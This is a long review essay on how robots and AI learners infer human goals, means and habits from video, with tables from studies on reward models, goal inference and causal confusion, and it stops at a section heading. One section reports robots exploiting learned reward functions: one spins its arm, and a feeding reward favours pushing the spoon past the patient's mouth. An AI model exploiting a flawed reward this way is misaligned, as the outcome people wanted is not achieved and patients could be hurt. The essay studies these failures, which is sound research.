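Reward models for robots have only recently begun to account for how a task is done. In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) tested three current models on videos of real robots that human evaluators had scored. The models ranked pairs of attempts in the same order as the evaluators 72% to 77% of the time for simple picking and placing, and 52% to 62% of the time for tool use, such as wiping a whiteboard. Guessing would give 50%. The evaluators scored success and manner together, so these figures don't measure how well the models judge manner alone.

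In one example from the same paper, the instruction was to lift a lid with two hands and put it on the table without hitting the bowl. The robot knocked the lid into the bowl, but all three models still gave it high scores despite the explicit constraint. Tian and colleagues blame the high scores on training data that consist mostly of successes.

Some newer systems therefore grade how a task is done separately from whether it is completed. The reward model in *FLORA* (2026) can score completion from 1 to 5, rate the handling moment by moment, or follow a marking scheme that the user writes. *Grana* (2026) introduces a test for such scores. Annotators pick out moments of good and poor handling from the same stage of a task, and the researchers count how often the good moment scores higher. The test had only 12 poor moments per task, so the result for any one model will be rough.

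Kong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting Imagined Futures*, grade short robot movements from 0 to 1 on task progress ($P$), goal correctness ($G$), quality of handling ($M$), stability ($E$) and safety ($S$). They combine the grades as

$$v = (0.35P + 0.30G + 0.20M + 0.15E)(0.35 + 0.65S)$$

A perfect movement scores 1. One that is perfect except for a safety grade of 0 would score 0.35, but a further rule caps it at 0.339. A network was then trained to predict these scores from video, and a second network to catch movements that the first one overrates.

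In a test on a real robot, the networks chose one recorded attempt from each of 60 sets of five. The first network alone chose 45 attempts that completed the task, but only 35 did so cleanly, without a collision, a wrong object or an unnecessary recovery. With the second network as a check, 47 of the chosen attempts were complete and 42 were clean, so the number of completed but messy attempts fell from ten to five. Counting only completed tasks would have missed most of this improvement.

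This doesn't amount to learning what people want by watching them. Kong and colleagues chose the weights in the formula, so they decided how much a collision counts relative to a wobble. Their training grades came from a simulator that records contacts and exact positions, which a video of somebody's kitchen does not. The camera can also point the wrong way. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the best of 27 systems ranked complete attempts well enough to choose among them, but none signaled when the view needed to judge the task was missing. Such a system could approve the work of the person who swept crumbs onto the floor without warning that the floor was out of sight.

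### Does the whole video settle it?

A learner can watch the whole recording, not just the last frame. Zhang and colleagues say that a full demonstration specifies the intended procedure as well as the final state. With a wide enough picture and a microphone, a learner could establish that the person caught the crumbs and made no noise, but not why they did it that way.

Suppose a person can clear crumbs into their hand or onto the floor, and a learner sees a clip of them using their hand. A house rule may require it, in which case they use their hand every time. They may strongly prefer it, say with a reward of 5 against 0, which in the Boltzmann model with β = 1 means they use their hand 99.3% of the time. Or they may not care and use it half the time. If the learner starts by thinking the three explanations equally likely, one clip puts the rule and the preference at 40% each and indifference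 at 20%. Ten clips from ten mornings, all showing the hand, nearly rule out indifference but put the rule at 52% and the preference at 48%. If people slip as often when following a rule as when following a preference, those two explanations stay equally likely however many mornings the learner sees. The difference matters for a robot that moves to a house without the rule.

The recording also shows only the way the person chose. Abel and colleagues make a related point using a robot on a grid with a goal and a fire. If the task is defined only by its best behaviour, the definition does not distinguish standing still, which is harmless, from walking into the fire. Similarly, a one-armed robot with no free hand to catch crumbs could not learn from a hundred clips of people sweeping them into a hand whether to use a plate, leave the crumbs on the table or brush them onto the floor.

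## Does a short clip show an end or only a means?

A one-armed robot can find a substitute for catching crumbs only if it knows why people catch them. Whole tasks raise the same difficulty. Suppose a five-second clip shows a man taking a carton of milk out of the fridge and putting it on the counter. The outcome state is milk on the counter, which hardly anyone wants for its own sake. He may want the milk for a bowl of cereal, and the cereal for his daughter, who has to eat before school. In that case, the milk on the counter and the bowl of cereal are both instrumental subgoals, which he pursues only because they help to reach a further end.

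The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe studied chains of this kind in *Intention* (1957). On her account, people act intentionally when we can ask them "why?" and expect a reason for acting. In her best-known example, a man is moving his arm up and down. If we keep asking why, he can say that he is working a pump, then that he is filling a house's water tank, and then that he is poisoning the people who live there with water he knows somebody has contaminated. Anscombe argues that he is doing one thing with four descriptions, and that each one after the first gives the purpose of the one before it.

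A man at the pump who knew nothing about the poison would look the same on film as the man who knew about it, but his answers to Anscombe's questions would go no further than filling the water tank. A learner that has only the film cannot ask either man and must infer the answers.

### Identical movements, opposite intentions

Some neuroscientists have proposed that we understand other people's actions by silently rehearsing their movements in our own motor system. They drew on the discovery of mirror neurons, brain cells that fire both when a monkey reaches for something and when it watches another animal do so. In *The motor theory of social cognition*, Jacob and Jeannerod (2005) object with the case of a man who is both Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde. As Jekyll, he is a surgeon who removes the appendix from anaesthetised patients. As Hyde, he makes the same movements on people who are awake, because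 he enjoys their pain. An observer who rehearsed the movements would get the same result both times, and so could not tell the operation from the torture. Jacob and Jeannerod conclude that rehearsing a movement is neither sufficient nor necessary for reading someone else's mind.

An observer in the room would notice whether the patient was asleep. The clue to the intention is in the surroundings, so a clip showing only the hands and the scalpel would leave it out. Similarly, a school bag by the door is better evidence of what the milk is for than the man's grip on the carton.

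Jacob (2008), in *What Do Mirror Neurons Contribute to Human Social Cognition?*, argues that mirror neurons help predict a person's next movement, whereas an observer can work out the intention behind a movement they have just seen only by reasoning backwards. Likewise, a video model trained to predict the next frame could learn that hands usually go from the milk to the cupboard without learning anything about who is having breakfast.

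Jacob and Jeannerod's case assumes that the movements are identical, but real movements may differ. Lewkowicz, Delevoye-Turrell and colleagues report in *Reading motor intention through mental imagery* that people's intentions affect how they move from early in an action. A precise enough recording might therefore separate some actions that look alike to the eye. It seems less likely to help with the milk, since a father has no obvious reason to lift a carton differently for his daughter's cereal than for his own.

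### Working backwards from a path

*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) proposes that people infer someone's goal by considering how that person would plan for each possible goal, then choosing the goal that best explains what the person did. Baker and colleagues tested the idea with animations of "aliens", drawn as small circles, moving around a grid of 17 by 9 squares towards goals marked A, B and C.

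The calculation starts with a model of the maze, including where the walls are and what each move costs. A straight step costs 1, a diagonal step about 1.4, and standing still also costs 1, until the alien reaches its goal. For each possible goal, the observer works out the cheapest way there from every square. The observer then assumes that the alien follows the Boltzmann rule, which gives the probability of the observed moves under each goal. Bayes' rule combines that probability with how likely each goal was to begin with:

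$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{moves, maze}) \propto P(\text{moves} \mid \text{goal, maze}) \times P(\text{goal} \mid \text{maze})$$

In one set of mazes, goal A was in the top right corner and goal B in the bottom right, with a wall rising from the bottom edge between the alien and B. If the wall is solid, an alien heading for either goal has to go over the top, so that route doesn't show which goal it is heading for. If the wall has a gap, an alien heading for B would go through it, and one that goes over the top is probably heading for A. People in the experiment reasoned the same way. When the alien had gone over the top despite the gap, they rated A nearly twice as likely as B, although its latest moves fitted either goal.

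Baker and colleagues compared four models of what observers assume. In the simplest, the alien has one fixed goal. In another, the goal can change along the way, and in a third, the alien can make a stop on the way to a final goal. The fourth is a crude rule that the alien wants whatever it has just moved towards.

In the first experiment, 16 people rated the goals while the alien was still moving. In the second, 16 people saw the whole path and judged what the alien's goal had been at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people saw an alien reach its goal up to four times and predicted which of two routes it would take from a new starting point. The table gives the correlation between each model's answers and people's average answers, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

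| Assumption about the alien | Goal while moving | Goal at an earlier moment | Route from a new start |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Only the last move counts | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

In the third experiment, only the model that allowed for a stop on the way to a goal matched people's predictions. The fixed-goal model always predicted the shortest route. In the changing-goal model, a detour counted as a change of goal, so the model predicted more changes later.

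These are strong correlations, and Baker and colleagues used a statistical check against overfitting. But the crude rule did almost as well as the best model in the first experiment, and most of the difference came from a few situations, such as the wall with a gap. The participants had also been told that the aliens were moving towards goals, so they didn't have to decide whether there was a goal. And the models matched people's guesses, which could be wrong about the goal. The circles in the animations had no goals beyond the ones the experimenters used to draw their paths.

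### How a detour reveals a stop

The third experiment is the most relevant to means and ends. Baker and colleagues point out that an observer can explain any path by inventing enough stops along it. Bayes' rule limits this because a goal that includes a stop starts out less probable than a simple one, so it becomes the more probable explanation only if it makes the observed path sufficiently more likely.

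Suppose someone's direct route home is 10 blocks and the route past a market is 14. The prior probability that they plan to stop at the market is 0.1, and anyone who plans to stop always takes the longer route. Someone who only wants to get home chooses each route with probability proportional to exp(−β × blocks). With β = 0.5, they would still take the longer route 12% of the time. Seeing one detour raises the probability of a planned stop to 0.48, and seeing a second on another day raises it to 0.89. If the route past the market is only one block longer, people who only want to get home take it 38% of the time, and seeing two such walks raises the probability of a planned stop only to 0.44.

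Participants' judgments followed this pattern. They became surer of a stop when it took the alien further out of its way and when the alien passed through the same square from several starting points.

Every animation in this experiment continued until the alien reached its final goal. A clip that ended at the market would make the market look like the destination, just as the milk clip makes the counter look like the milk's destination. The model also treats a stop as a place the alien intends to visit, but does not represent why, so it would predict that a shopper will walk to the market even on a day when it is closed. An observer can therefore learn that someone regularly stops at a place without learning whether they value the stop itself or only what they get from it.

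### From milk to cereal

The same arithmetic works for the man at the fridge. Suppose a learner considers three purposes: making tea, making cereal and throwing the milk out because it is old. Based on its information about this kitchen, it assigns them prior probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The probability that he would take out the milk is 0.6 if he is making tea, since some people drink it black, 0.9 if he is making cereal and 1 if he is throwing the milk out. Multiplying each prior by the matching probability gives 0.30, 0.27 and 0.20, and dividing these by their sum, 0.77, gives the second column below.

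Now the man puts a bowl on the counter. The probability of this is 0.9 if he is making cereal and 0.02 if he is making tea or throwing out milk.

| Purpose | Before the clip | After the milk | After the bowl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.02 |
| Cereal | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.96 |
| Throwing it out | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.02 |

After seeing only the milk, the learner's best guess is still tea, but that guess would be wrong 61% of the time. The bowl then makes the learner nearly certain of cereal, partly because the list of purposes is short and a purpose missing from it can never gain any probability. Suppose we add pancakes with a prior of 0.1, shrink the other priors in proportion, and assume that someone making pancakes takes out both the milk and a bowl as often as someone making cereal. The probability of cereal then reaches only 0.71, and that of pancakes is 0.26.

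The bowl also doesn't show who the cereal is for, since the man might take out the same milk and bowl for himself. A small plastic bowl with a cartoon on it would make it more likely that the cereal is for the daughter. We would need other evidence to know why he wants her to eat now, for example because she has school or because she has been ill.

### People and models guessing from first-person video

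Companies want machines to make guesses of this kind. *Embodied AI Agents* (Fung, Bachrach and colleagues, 2025) describes research at Meta on AI glasses, including an approach that trains models to predict a wearer's goals directly from what the glasses record. The wearer would then not have to spell out every request.

Researchers at Meta built a test for this called WAGIBench. In *Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents* (2025), Veerabadran, Xiao and colleagues had 348 participants wear camera glasses and act out 165 scripted scenes, producing 3,477 recordings. Each script included a goal for the assistant. In one, a participant puts an object in the recycling bin and has a different kind of item in front of them, and the assistant's goal is to search for whether that item can be recycled.

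When choosing the right goal from four similar ones, people were right 93% of the time and the best model 84%. The 584 questions used clips in which sight and sound were enough to identify the goal and annotators had agreed closely, so people would probably do worse on less tidy footage. Stating the goal in their own words was much harder for models. A language model graded these answers 1 for very relevant, 0.5 for borderline and 0 for irrelevant, and it agreed with human graders about as often as they agreed with each other. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, averaged 0.55. Veerabadran and colleagues describe this as producing relevant goals 55% of the time, but the average may include many borderline answers. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems.

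Information from outside the picture often helped. Models did better when they also had a transcript of the sound. In one failure, the speech software had missed a man saying he was looking for his keys.

Where a person looks is another clue to why they are acting. In *In the Eye of MLLM*, Peng, Hua and colleagues (2025) used first-person video with eye-tracking to write 1,757 five-option multiple-choice questions about what the wearer looked at, in what order, and why they did things. People got 83.8% right. The best model got 60.5% from the video alone and 66.3% when it also had a heat map of the wearer's gaze. On the "why" questions, the heat map raised the same model's score from 79.3% to 84.3%, while people got 95.2%.

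The most direct test of means and ends is *EgoIntent*, in which Pan, Wong and colleagues (2026) divided 32 first-person videos of activities such as cooking, repairs and gardening into 3,014 steps of at most ten seconds. They cut each clip just before the step's result became visible. From the clip, a model had to say what the person was trying to do in that step, why the step mattered to the larger procedure, and what the person would do next. A language model then scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched an annotator's.

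| | What | Why | Next | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, 320 steps | 78.3 | 73.1 | 60.8 | 70.7 |
| Best model, same 320 steps | 59.7 | 56.2 | 45.5 | 53.8 |
| Best model, all 3,014 steps | 58.0 | 63.6 | 43.8 | 55.1 |

The best of the 15 models was ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.1-Turbo. Several came out in 2026, including Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, which averaged 41.5 on the full set. None came from OpenAI or Anthropic, so the gap between people and the strongest current systems may be smaller than the table shows.

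Some of the difficulty comes from the clips themselves. For the "next" question, people judged that 32.8% of the steps they examined had several reasonable answers and that another 29.1% could not be reliably predicted. Pan and colleagues also showed four models a little more of the video. When the clip included the result of the step, the average score for "what" rose by 7.8 points, but the score for "why" rose by only 1.9. Showing the start of the next step instead raised "why" by 2.3 points over the original clip. The extra seconds mainly helped the models identify what the person was doing and did little to help them identify the purpose.

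The same four models made poor use of the order of events. Shuffling the frames clearly hurt only one of them, and three did better with the last frame alone than with the whole clip. By contrast, when the alien's latest moves in Baker and colleagues' mazes were ambiguous, the people watching relied on how it had started out. Adding 15 seconds of earlier footage lowered the scores of three models. However, each model received only 16 frames, so a longer history meant fewer pictures of the current step.

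### Where the right answers come from

None of these three benchmarks got its correct answers by asking the people in the videos what they wanted. WAGIBench's answers came from the scripts. Veerabadran and colleagues paid participants $50 an hour, so someone who dropped a box in the recycling bin may have mainly wanted to finish the scene. The researchers collected 264 hours of video, kept 155 after checking its quality, and cut that to 29 by removing whatever was off-script. Most of the off-script footage presumably looked more like ordinary life, in which people wander about and do things for several reasons at once.

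Pan and colleagues had annotators watch the video and write the answers, while Peng and colleagues had a language model write the questions and answers, which people then checked. One of the model's questions is why the wearer shuffled the cards during a game, and the answer given is to make the game fair. That is a sensible guess, but some people shuffle because it is their turn or because they like the feel of the cards. The model that scored best may also have had an advantage, because it belongs to the same family, Qwen2.5-VL, as the model that wrote the questions.

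Poor results on these tests are more informative than good ones. A model that misses a goal 93% of viewers can pick out has failed to use evidence in the recording. A correct answer shows only that the model reached the conclusion a scriptwriter or careful viewer would reach, and that conclusion may be wrong. For example, an annotator and a model could both assume the cereal is for the man's daughter when he was about to eat it himself.

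The tests also cover immediate purposes but not the larger ones behind them. About two-thirds of the goals in WAGIBench are searches, and people search for recycling rules because they want to do something with the answer. EgoIntent covers how a step contributes to the procedure, so a correct answer might be that someone is chopping an onion for soup, without saying who the soup is for.

### When a step becomes the goal

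Mistaking a step for the goal may do no harm on an ordinary school morning, since a robot that aims to get milk onto the counter and one that aims to get the child fed will both open the fridge. In some cases, engineers can move reward from the end of a task to an earlier step without changing which behaviour is best.

The two robots behave differently when the step stops helping. If the girl has already eaten at a friend's house, the first robot still takes out the milk and leaves it to get warm. If the milk has run out, the first robot looks for more, while the second can make toast. If the girl has become allergic to milk, the first robot puts her in danger, and more practice will only make it better at taking out the milk.

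A learner can also infer too distant a goal. Suppose the man promised his daughter the cereal she likes, and a robot concludes that he only wants her fed. It might serve porridge, which would feed her but break his promise. People often care about a step both for itself and for what it leads to, so it can be a mistake to replace that step with another that reaches the same end.

As with the kettle, footage from a morning when the girl is away would help. If the man leaves the milk in the fridge that day, he was probably taking it out for her. If he takes it out anyway, he may want it for himself, or he may be acting out of habit.

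## How can habits and accidental details be told apart from goals?

Recordings include many details that accompany a person's goal without being part of it. Some are habits, such as tapping a teaspoon twice on the rim of a mug. Similarly, a father who takes out the milk on a morning when his daughter is away may do it only because he does it every morning. Other details are accidental, such as a bowl standing beside the cup. Researchers call it causal confusion when a learner mistakes something that merely accompanies an action for the reason behind it.

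### Braking when the brake light is on

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example. An engineer trains a neural network to predict what a human driver does in each frame of a recording. The camera also films the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the network can predict braking well from the light without using the road. When the network drives, it waits for the light before braking, but the light comes on only when it brakes. A network trained with the dashboard covered has to rely on pedestrians and other cars, and it drives well.

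A hypothetical example shows why the recordings don't expose the error. Suppose the driver brakes for 20 frames in every 200, and the brake light in each frame shows whether the driver was braking one frame earlier. A network that learns to brake when the light is on is wrong only in the frame where braking starts and the frame just after it ends, so it matches the driver in 99% of frames. It would seem better than a network that looks for pedestrians and matches the driver in 97%. But the network that relies on the light never brakes when it drives, because the light comes on only after braking has started.

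New recordings of the same driver don't reveal the problem either, because the light and the brake go together there too. The problem appears only when the learner's own actions determine whether the light is on. Extra information can therefore make a learner worse by adding a cue that fits the recordings but fails on the road. Such a cue is often easier to learn than the real reason for braking. *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025) explains that a learner may rely on a background texture rather than an object's shape because the texture is easier to learn, even if the shape predicts the right action better.

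Under the same rule, a car that starts with the light on would never release the brake. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar fault in cars trained by imitation, which often stop at a traffic light and then stay there.

### Adding one input to five tasks

The brake light is an illustration, but de Haan and colleagues also ran experiments on five simulated tasks: a car that has to rock its way up a hill, a one-legged hopping robot, and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. The demonstrators were programs the researchers had already trained. In one version of each task, the learner also received the demonstrator's previous action, which appeared in the Atari games as a small number in the corner of the screen.

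The learners predicted unseen recordings almost perfectly with or without this extra input. When they acted on their own, the learners with the extra input either needed many more demonstrations to match the others or never caught up. In Pong, the extra input improved predictions on unseen recordings but lowered the game score.

De Haan and colleagues also reproduce figures from an earlier driving study set in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. One network received the current scene and the car's recent path, and another received only the scene. The network with the path predicted held-out recordings better, with an error score of 0.83 against 0.99, but it drove worse. Its distance score was about half as high (145 against 269), and it had more than twice as many interventions (2.9 against 1.3) and about twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4). The difference in collisions is the least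 certain because the counts varied a lot between runs.

Statistics on the recordings alone may not show which inputs cause the demonstrator's actions. In the hill task, de Haan and colleagues measured how much information each input gave about the demonstrator's next action. The two real causes scored 0.38 and 0.71 bits, and the previous action, which had no influence, scored 0.65. After they accounted for the situation and action one step earlier, all three scores fell below 0.03, and a standard method for finding causes would have identified none of the inputs as a cause. Samsami and colleagues did get useful results from recordings alone, using a system that looks for features whose past helps to predict the car's speed. In a simulator, it cut failures caused by the car staying stopped by more than 75%. But this method identifies true causes only if the recording includes everything that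 might affect the speed.

### Two repairs that need more than a recording

De Haan and colleagues' method searches for the set of inputs that affect the demonstrator. Each input either does or does not, so $n$ inputs give $2^n$ possible sets, or about a billion for the 30 inputs they used in Pong. They trained one network to act on any of these sets by hiding random inputs from it. They then looked for the right set either by asking the demonstrator what to do in the situations where the candidate sets led to the most different actions, or by letting the network act on different sets and seeing which scored best. To avoid trying a billion sets, they assumed that each input contributes separately to the score.

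Letting the candidates act and asking the demonstrator both found the true causes in the hill and hopping tasks. Letting the candidates act took only tens of attempts, while a rival method needed about 1,500 to do equally well at hopping. Asking the demonstrator did not work on the Atari games.

Neither approach can be used on an ordinary kitchen video. The person in the video cannot answer questions, and the search relied on scores from the task's reward function, which is what the learner is trying to infer.

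Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues use neither questions nor scores in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023). They reason that an accidental detail usually goes along with an action because both depend on something earlier. If researchers choose the starting situation at random, nothing earlier can link the two at the first step. The algorithm keeps the features of the first image that vary with some part of the starting situation which also affects the demonstrator's next few actions, and hides the rest. Pfrommer and colleagues prove that, given unlimited recordings and certain assumptions, the algorithm will almost never hide a feature that the demonstrator uses.

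The method was tested on a cart that balances a pole and on a two-jointed arm. The demonstrator's last action appeared as a coloured square in the corner of the image in the cart task, and as a moving red dot in the arm task. The method clearly beat plain imitation in both. It did nearly as well as covering the corner by hand, although a gap remained for the arm. Applying this to the tea-maker would mean setting up the kitchen differently each morning, with the near mug sometimes dirty and the kettle sometimes cold. An experimenter can do that, but nobody did it for the videos that companies collect.

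### Objectives learned from comparisons

The learners so far copy actions, but learners that infer a reward function can make the same mistake, as Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They generated attempts at three simulated tasks and trained a network to give the better attempt in each pair a higher total reward. They used a known reward function instead of a person's judgment to determine which attempt was better, so they could check the learned reward against the true one. They then trained robots on the learned reward and on the true one. The table shows results for 52,326 comparisons, averaged over three runs.

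| Task | Unseen pairs ranked correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned reward functions also scored the failing robots higher than the successful ones, so the robots had correctly optimized the reward they were given. In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun. Fast movement was slightly correlated with high reward in the training attempts, and the robot exploited this correlation by spinning far faster than anything in the data.

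The feeding error is more subtle. In nearly all the training attempts, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so the reward could depend on the signed distance $d$ instead of its absolute value. The correct rule, $-|d|$, and the learned rule, $-d$, both give −10 when the spoon is 10 cm in front of the mouth and 0 when it arrives. If the spoon goes 20 cm past the mouth, behind the patient's head, the correct rule gives −20 and the learned one gives +20.

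Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint angles greatly improved the reaching robot, but not the feeding robot, because the feeding robot's error involved a relevant input. Mistakes in the comparisons also made behaviour worse in ways that accuracy scores did not reflect. Some reward functions that ranked 99.5% of unseen pairs correctly led to worse behaviour than others that ranked 98.5% correctly. Tien and colleagues tried penalising robots for straying from the behaviour in the training data, but the robots exploited the penalty and did even worse.

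### Asking people to point at what matters

Another approach is to have the demonstrator say what they are paying attention to. Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025), in *CIVIL*, begin with a proof that demonstrations alone can leave this open however many there are. In a simplified form, suppose a robot learns to reach for a cup at position $c$, and a bowl always stands 10 cm to its right, at $b = c + 10$. The correct rule for the hand is $h = c$, but the following rule fits every demonstration equally well for any value of $w$:

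$$h = w\,c + (1 - w)(b - 10)$$

If $w$ is 0.5 and someone moves the bowl 30 cm, the hand misses the cup by 15 cm. This is an identification problem, so more demonstrations with the bowl in its usual place won't help.

In CIVIL, people stick small printed markers on the objects that matter and describe what they are doing, for example "pick up the cup". Software finds those objects in the images and blacks out everything else. The robot learns the task from the masked images. Another network is then trained to extract the same information from ordinary images, so the robot doesn't need the markers or the speech later.

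In simulation, robots learned to pick up a red block from 120 demonstrations in which the block was always on the left or right of a table. When the block was in the middle, the robot trained with CIVIL almost always succeeded, while those trained with the other methods succeeded less than 20% of the time.

Dai and colleagues then had ten people teach a real robot arm to put a cup under a coffee machine, with five minutes for each method. People gave about 11 demonstrations without markers and speech, and about nine with them. The researchers pooled the demonstrations and trained on seven minutes' worth from each method. The robot succeeded in more than 77% of tests with CIVIL and about 40% without it, despite having fewer demonstrations with CIVIL. The study was small, with nine test arrangements and three training runs, and eight of the ten participants had interacted with robots before.

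Dai and colleagues describe the markers as showing the robot *why* a person acts, but the markers do so only in a narrow sense. A marker on the coffee machine shows the robot that the machine's position matters, but not whether the coffee is for a guest. The experimenters had also chosen the task and shown participants a video of it.

### The spoon that always gets two taps

Methods for avoiding causal confusion look for whatever the demonstrator was responding to, but finding what triggers a habit doesn't reveal a goal. If someone always taps their spoon twice on the rim after stirring their tea, a learner free of causal confusion would identify lifting out the spoon as the trigger. That wouldn't show whether the person wants to keep the spoon from dripping, enjoys the sound, or has simply always done it.

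The Boltzmann model handles this badly because it attributes regular behaviour to a strong preference. Suppose a person chooses tea over coffee on 90 mornings out of 100 and taps the spoon on 99. With β = 1, the inferred reward for tea is about 2.2 higher than for coffee (the natural logarithm of 90/10), and the inferred reward for tapping is about 4.6 higher than for not tapping. The learner would conclude that tapping the spoon matters about twice as much as having tea. More recordings of the same person would make it more confident in that conclusion.

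People keep up habits that no longer get them anything they want. In *The Pull of the Past* (2011), Neal, Wood and colleagues gave cinema-goers either fresh or stale popcorn. People with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate as much when it was stale as when it was fresh. They ate less stale popcorn than fresh when they watched something in a different setting or had to eat with their non-dominant hand. A learner with footage only from the cinema would have inferred that they liked stale popcorn.

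This suggests testing the spoon example by changing what the taps achieve. Tapping the rim of a soft paper cup does little to remove the drops. Someone who wants a dry spoon might shake it over the sink instead, while someone acting out of habit would probably still tap the cup. A person can also have both a habit and a reason for it, in which case the test shows only which was stronger on that occasion.

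### When other people help

Recordings of other people can also reduce this error. Suppose one person in ten taps the spoon. Ten recordings of a single tapper will all contain the taps, but on average only about one in ten recordings of different people will. Given the second set, a learner that keeps only what the recordings share would drop the taps, as it dropped the damp counter. Both sets contain ten recordings, so the improvement comes from the variety. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) similarly notes that, for robots, more data reduces such shortcuts only when it adds the relevant variation.

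*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) shows how accidental details can be told apart from goals when most of the data share the same accidental pattern. A robot had to pull a book from a shelf horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lay on top of it. In the demonstrations, each movement appeared more often with a particular background colour. One method traced the robot's failures to the demonstrations behind them, which were horizontal pulls against a white background. After the researchers rebalanced the data, the robot succeeded in 84% of tests. A rival method wrongly identified the stacked book as the cause. Such rebalancing requires some demonstrations that break the pattern and someone who can tell when the robot has failed.

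Researchers have also tried to build a preference for shared features into the learner. Ovinnikov and Buhmann (2023), in *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance*, added a penalty for relying on features whose link with expert behaviour changes from one setting to another. They tested it on a simple navigation task in which the demonstrators all headed for a target but made different intermediate stops. They report a consistent improvement, but on this task the penalty beat the plain method in only 16 of 32 comparisons. With the best of the four penalty strengths, it did better in seven of eight, but picking that strength required the true reward function. The gains on simulated walking robots were larger.

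Variety across people also has a drawback. If the one person in ten who taps does it because she can't stand drips on the counter, the learner discards her goal along with the other nine people's habits. Pooled recordings are better for learning what a task usually involves than for learning what one person wants. Learning what one person wants takes recordings of that person in different circumstances.

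Pooling also fails when everyone shares a custom. In a country where people take off their shoes at the door, recordings from a thousand homes will all show it, and the learner will treat it as part of coming home. Recordings from other countries would show that people can come home without doing it, but they would not show that people in the first country don't care about the custom. Many of them would be upset if a visitor kept shoes on, so the custom is a constraint for them.

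### Children who copy useless steps

Children face a similar problem when they watch adults. In *Rational imitation in preverbal infants* (2002), Gergely, Bekkering and Király showed 14-month-olds an adult who switched on a lamp by leaning forward and pressing it with her forehead. Some infants saw her do this while her hands were busy holding a blanket around herself, and others saw her do it with her hands free. When the infants later got to use the lamp, 69% of those who had seen her with free hands used their foreheads, compared with 21% of those who had seen her with busy hands.

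Gergely and colleagues argue that infants look for a reason why the adult used her forehead. If her hands were busy, that explains it, and the infants can use their own hands. If her hands were free, she must have had some other reason, so the infants copy her. Baker and colleagues' observers made a similar inference about detours in a maze.

Later experiments cast doubt on this explanation. Paulus, Hunnius and colleagues (2011), in *Imitation in Infancy*, tested 95 infants in five versions of the task. They concluded that copying depended more on how well infants could match the adult's movement to their own movements than on whether the adult's movement looked sensible. Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants*, suspected that the blanket had distracted the infants. When they changed how much the surroundings stood out, they got the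 opposite of the original pattern. The infants' choices are therefore weak evidence that infants reason about why somebody acted.

Older children often copy steps that plainly do nothing, which psychologists call overimitation. In Horner and Whiten's *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching* (2005), an adult used a stick to get a reward out of a box. Some of the adult's actions, such as pushing the stick into a hole in the top, had no effect on the reward. Young chimpanzees copied these actions too when the box was opaque, but mostly left them out when it was transparent and they could see that the actions achieved nothing. Children aged three and four copied them with both boxes.

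One explanation is that children misunderstand how the box works. In *The hidden structure of overimitation* (2007), Lyons, Young and Keil argue that children automatically treat an adult's deliberate actions on an unfamiliar object as necessary. In their experiments, children kept copying the useless steps under time pressure, and even after being directly warned to leave them out. If the children had only been trying to please the experimenter, the warnings should have stopped them.

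The other explanation is that children think the steps are the proper way to do the task. Kenward (2012), in *Over-imitating preschoolers believe unnecessary actions are normative*, had 48 children aged three and five watch a demonstration with a puppet. When the puppet left out the useless step, most of the children protested, and some said the puppet should have done it. A child who only thought the step was necessary might also correct a puppet that skipped it, but would have less reason to object once the puppet had succeeded without it.

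How much children copy also varies between cultures. Berl and Hewlett (2015), in *Cultural Variation in the Use of Overimitation by the Aka and Ngandu of the Congo Basin*, gave a similar task to children from the Aka, who are hunter-gatherers, and the Ngandu, their farming neighbours. Among children who got the reward, 60% of the Aka went straight for it without copying the adult's method, compared with 15% of the Ngandu. The difference suggests that children learn partly from those around them how far to trust an adult's way of doing things.

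A robot that watches the same demonstration also has to decide whether to copy the useless step. If the step is a mistake or a habit, the robot can drop it and save time. If it is a convention, people may object when the robot skips it, even though it still gets the reward out of the box. A child can test this by leaving the step out and seeing whether anyone complains, but a learner that has only the recording has no way to run that test.

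## What if the reason for an action is outside the frame?

When a learner mistakes a brake light for the reason a driver brakes, the recording still shows the real reason, a pedestrian. Often the reason is missing from the recording. Facts that shaped someone's behaviour but do not appear in the recording are its hidden context. Hidden context can make a choice look like a matter of taste when the person had little say in it, as in these variations on the tea clip.

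| What the camera does not show | What the person does | What a learner might infer |
|---|---|---|
| A baby is asleep next door | Lifts the kettle before it clicks off | Likes tea made below boiling |
| Money is short until payday | Uses the cheapest tea bags | Likes the cheap brand |
| The landlord bans gas rings | Boils water in an electric kettle | Likes electric kettles |
| The forecast is for heavy rain | Makes tea instead of walking to the café | Likes their own tea better |
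| They wrongly believe the near mug is dirty | Takes the far mug | Likes the far mug |

A robot that stocked the cupboard on this evidence would go on buying the cheap tea after payday.

### Drawing the hidden cause

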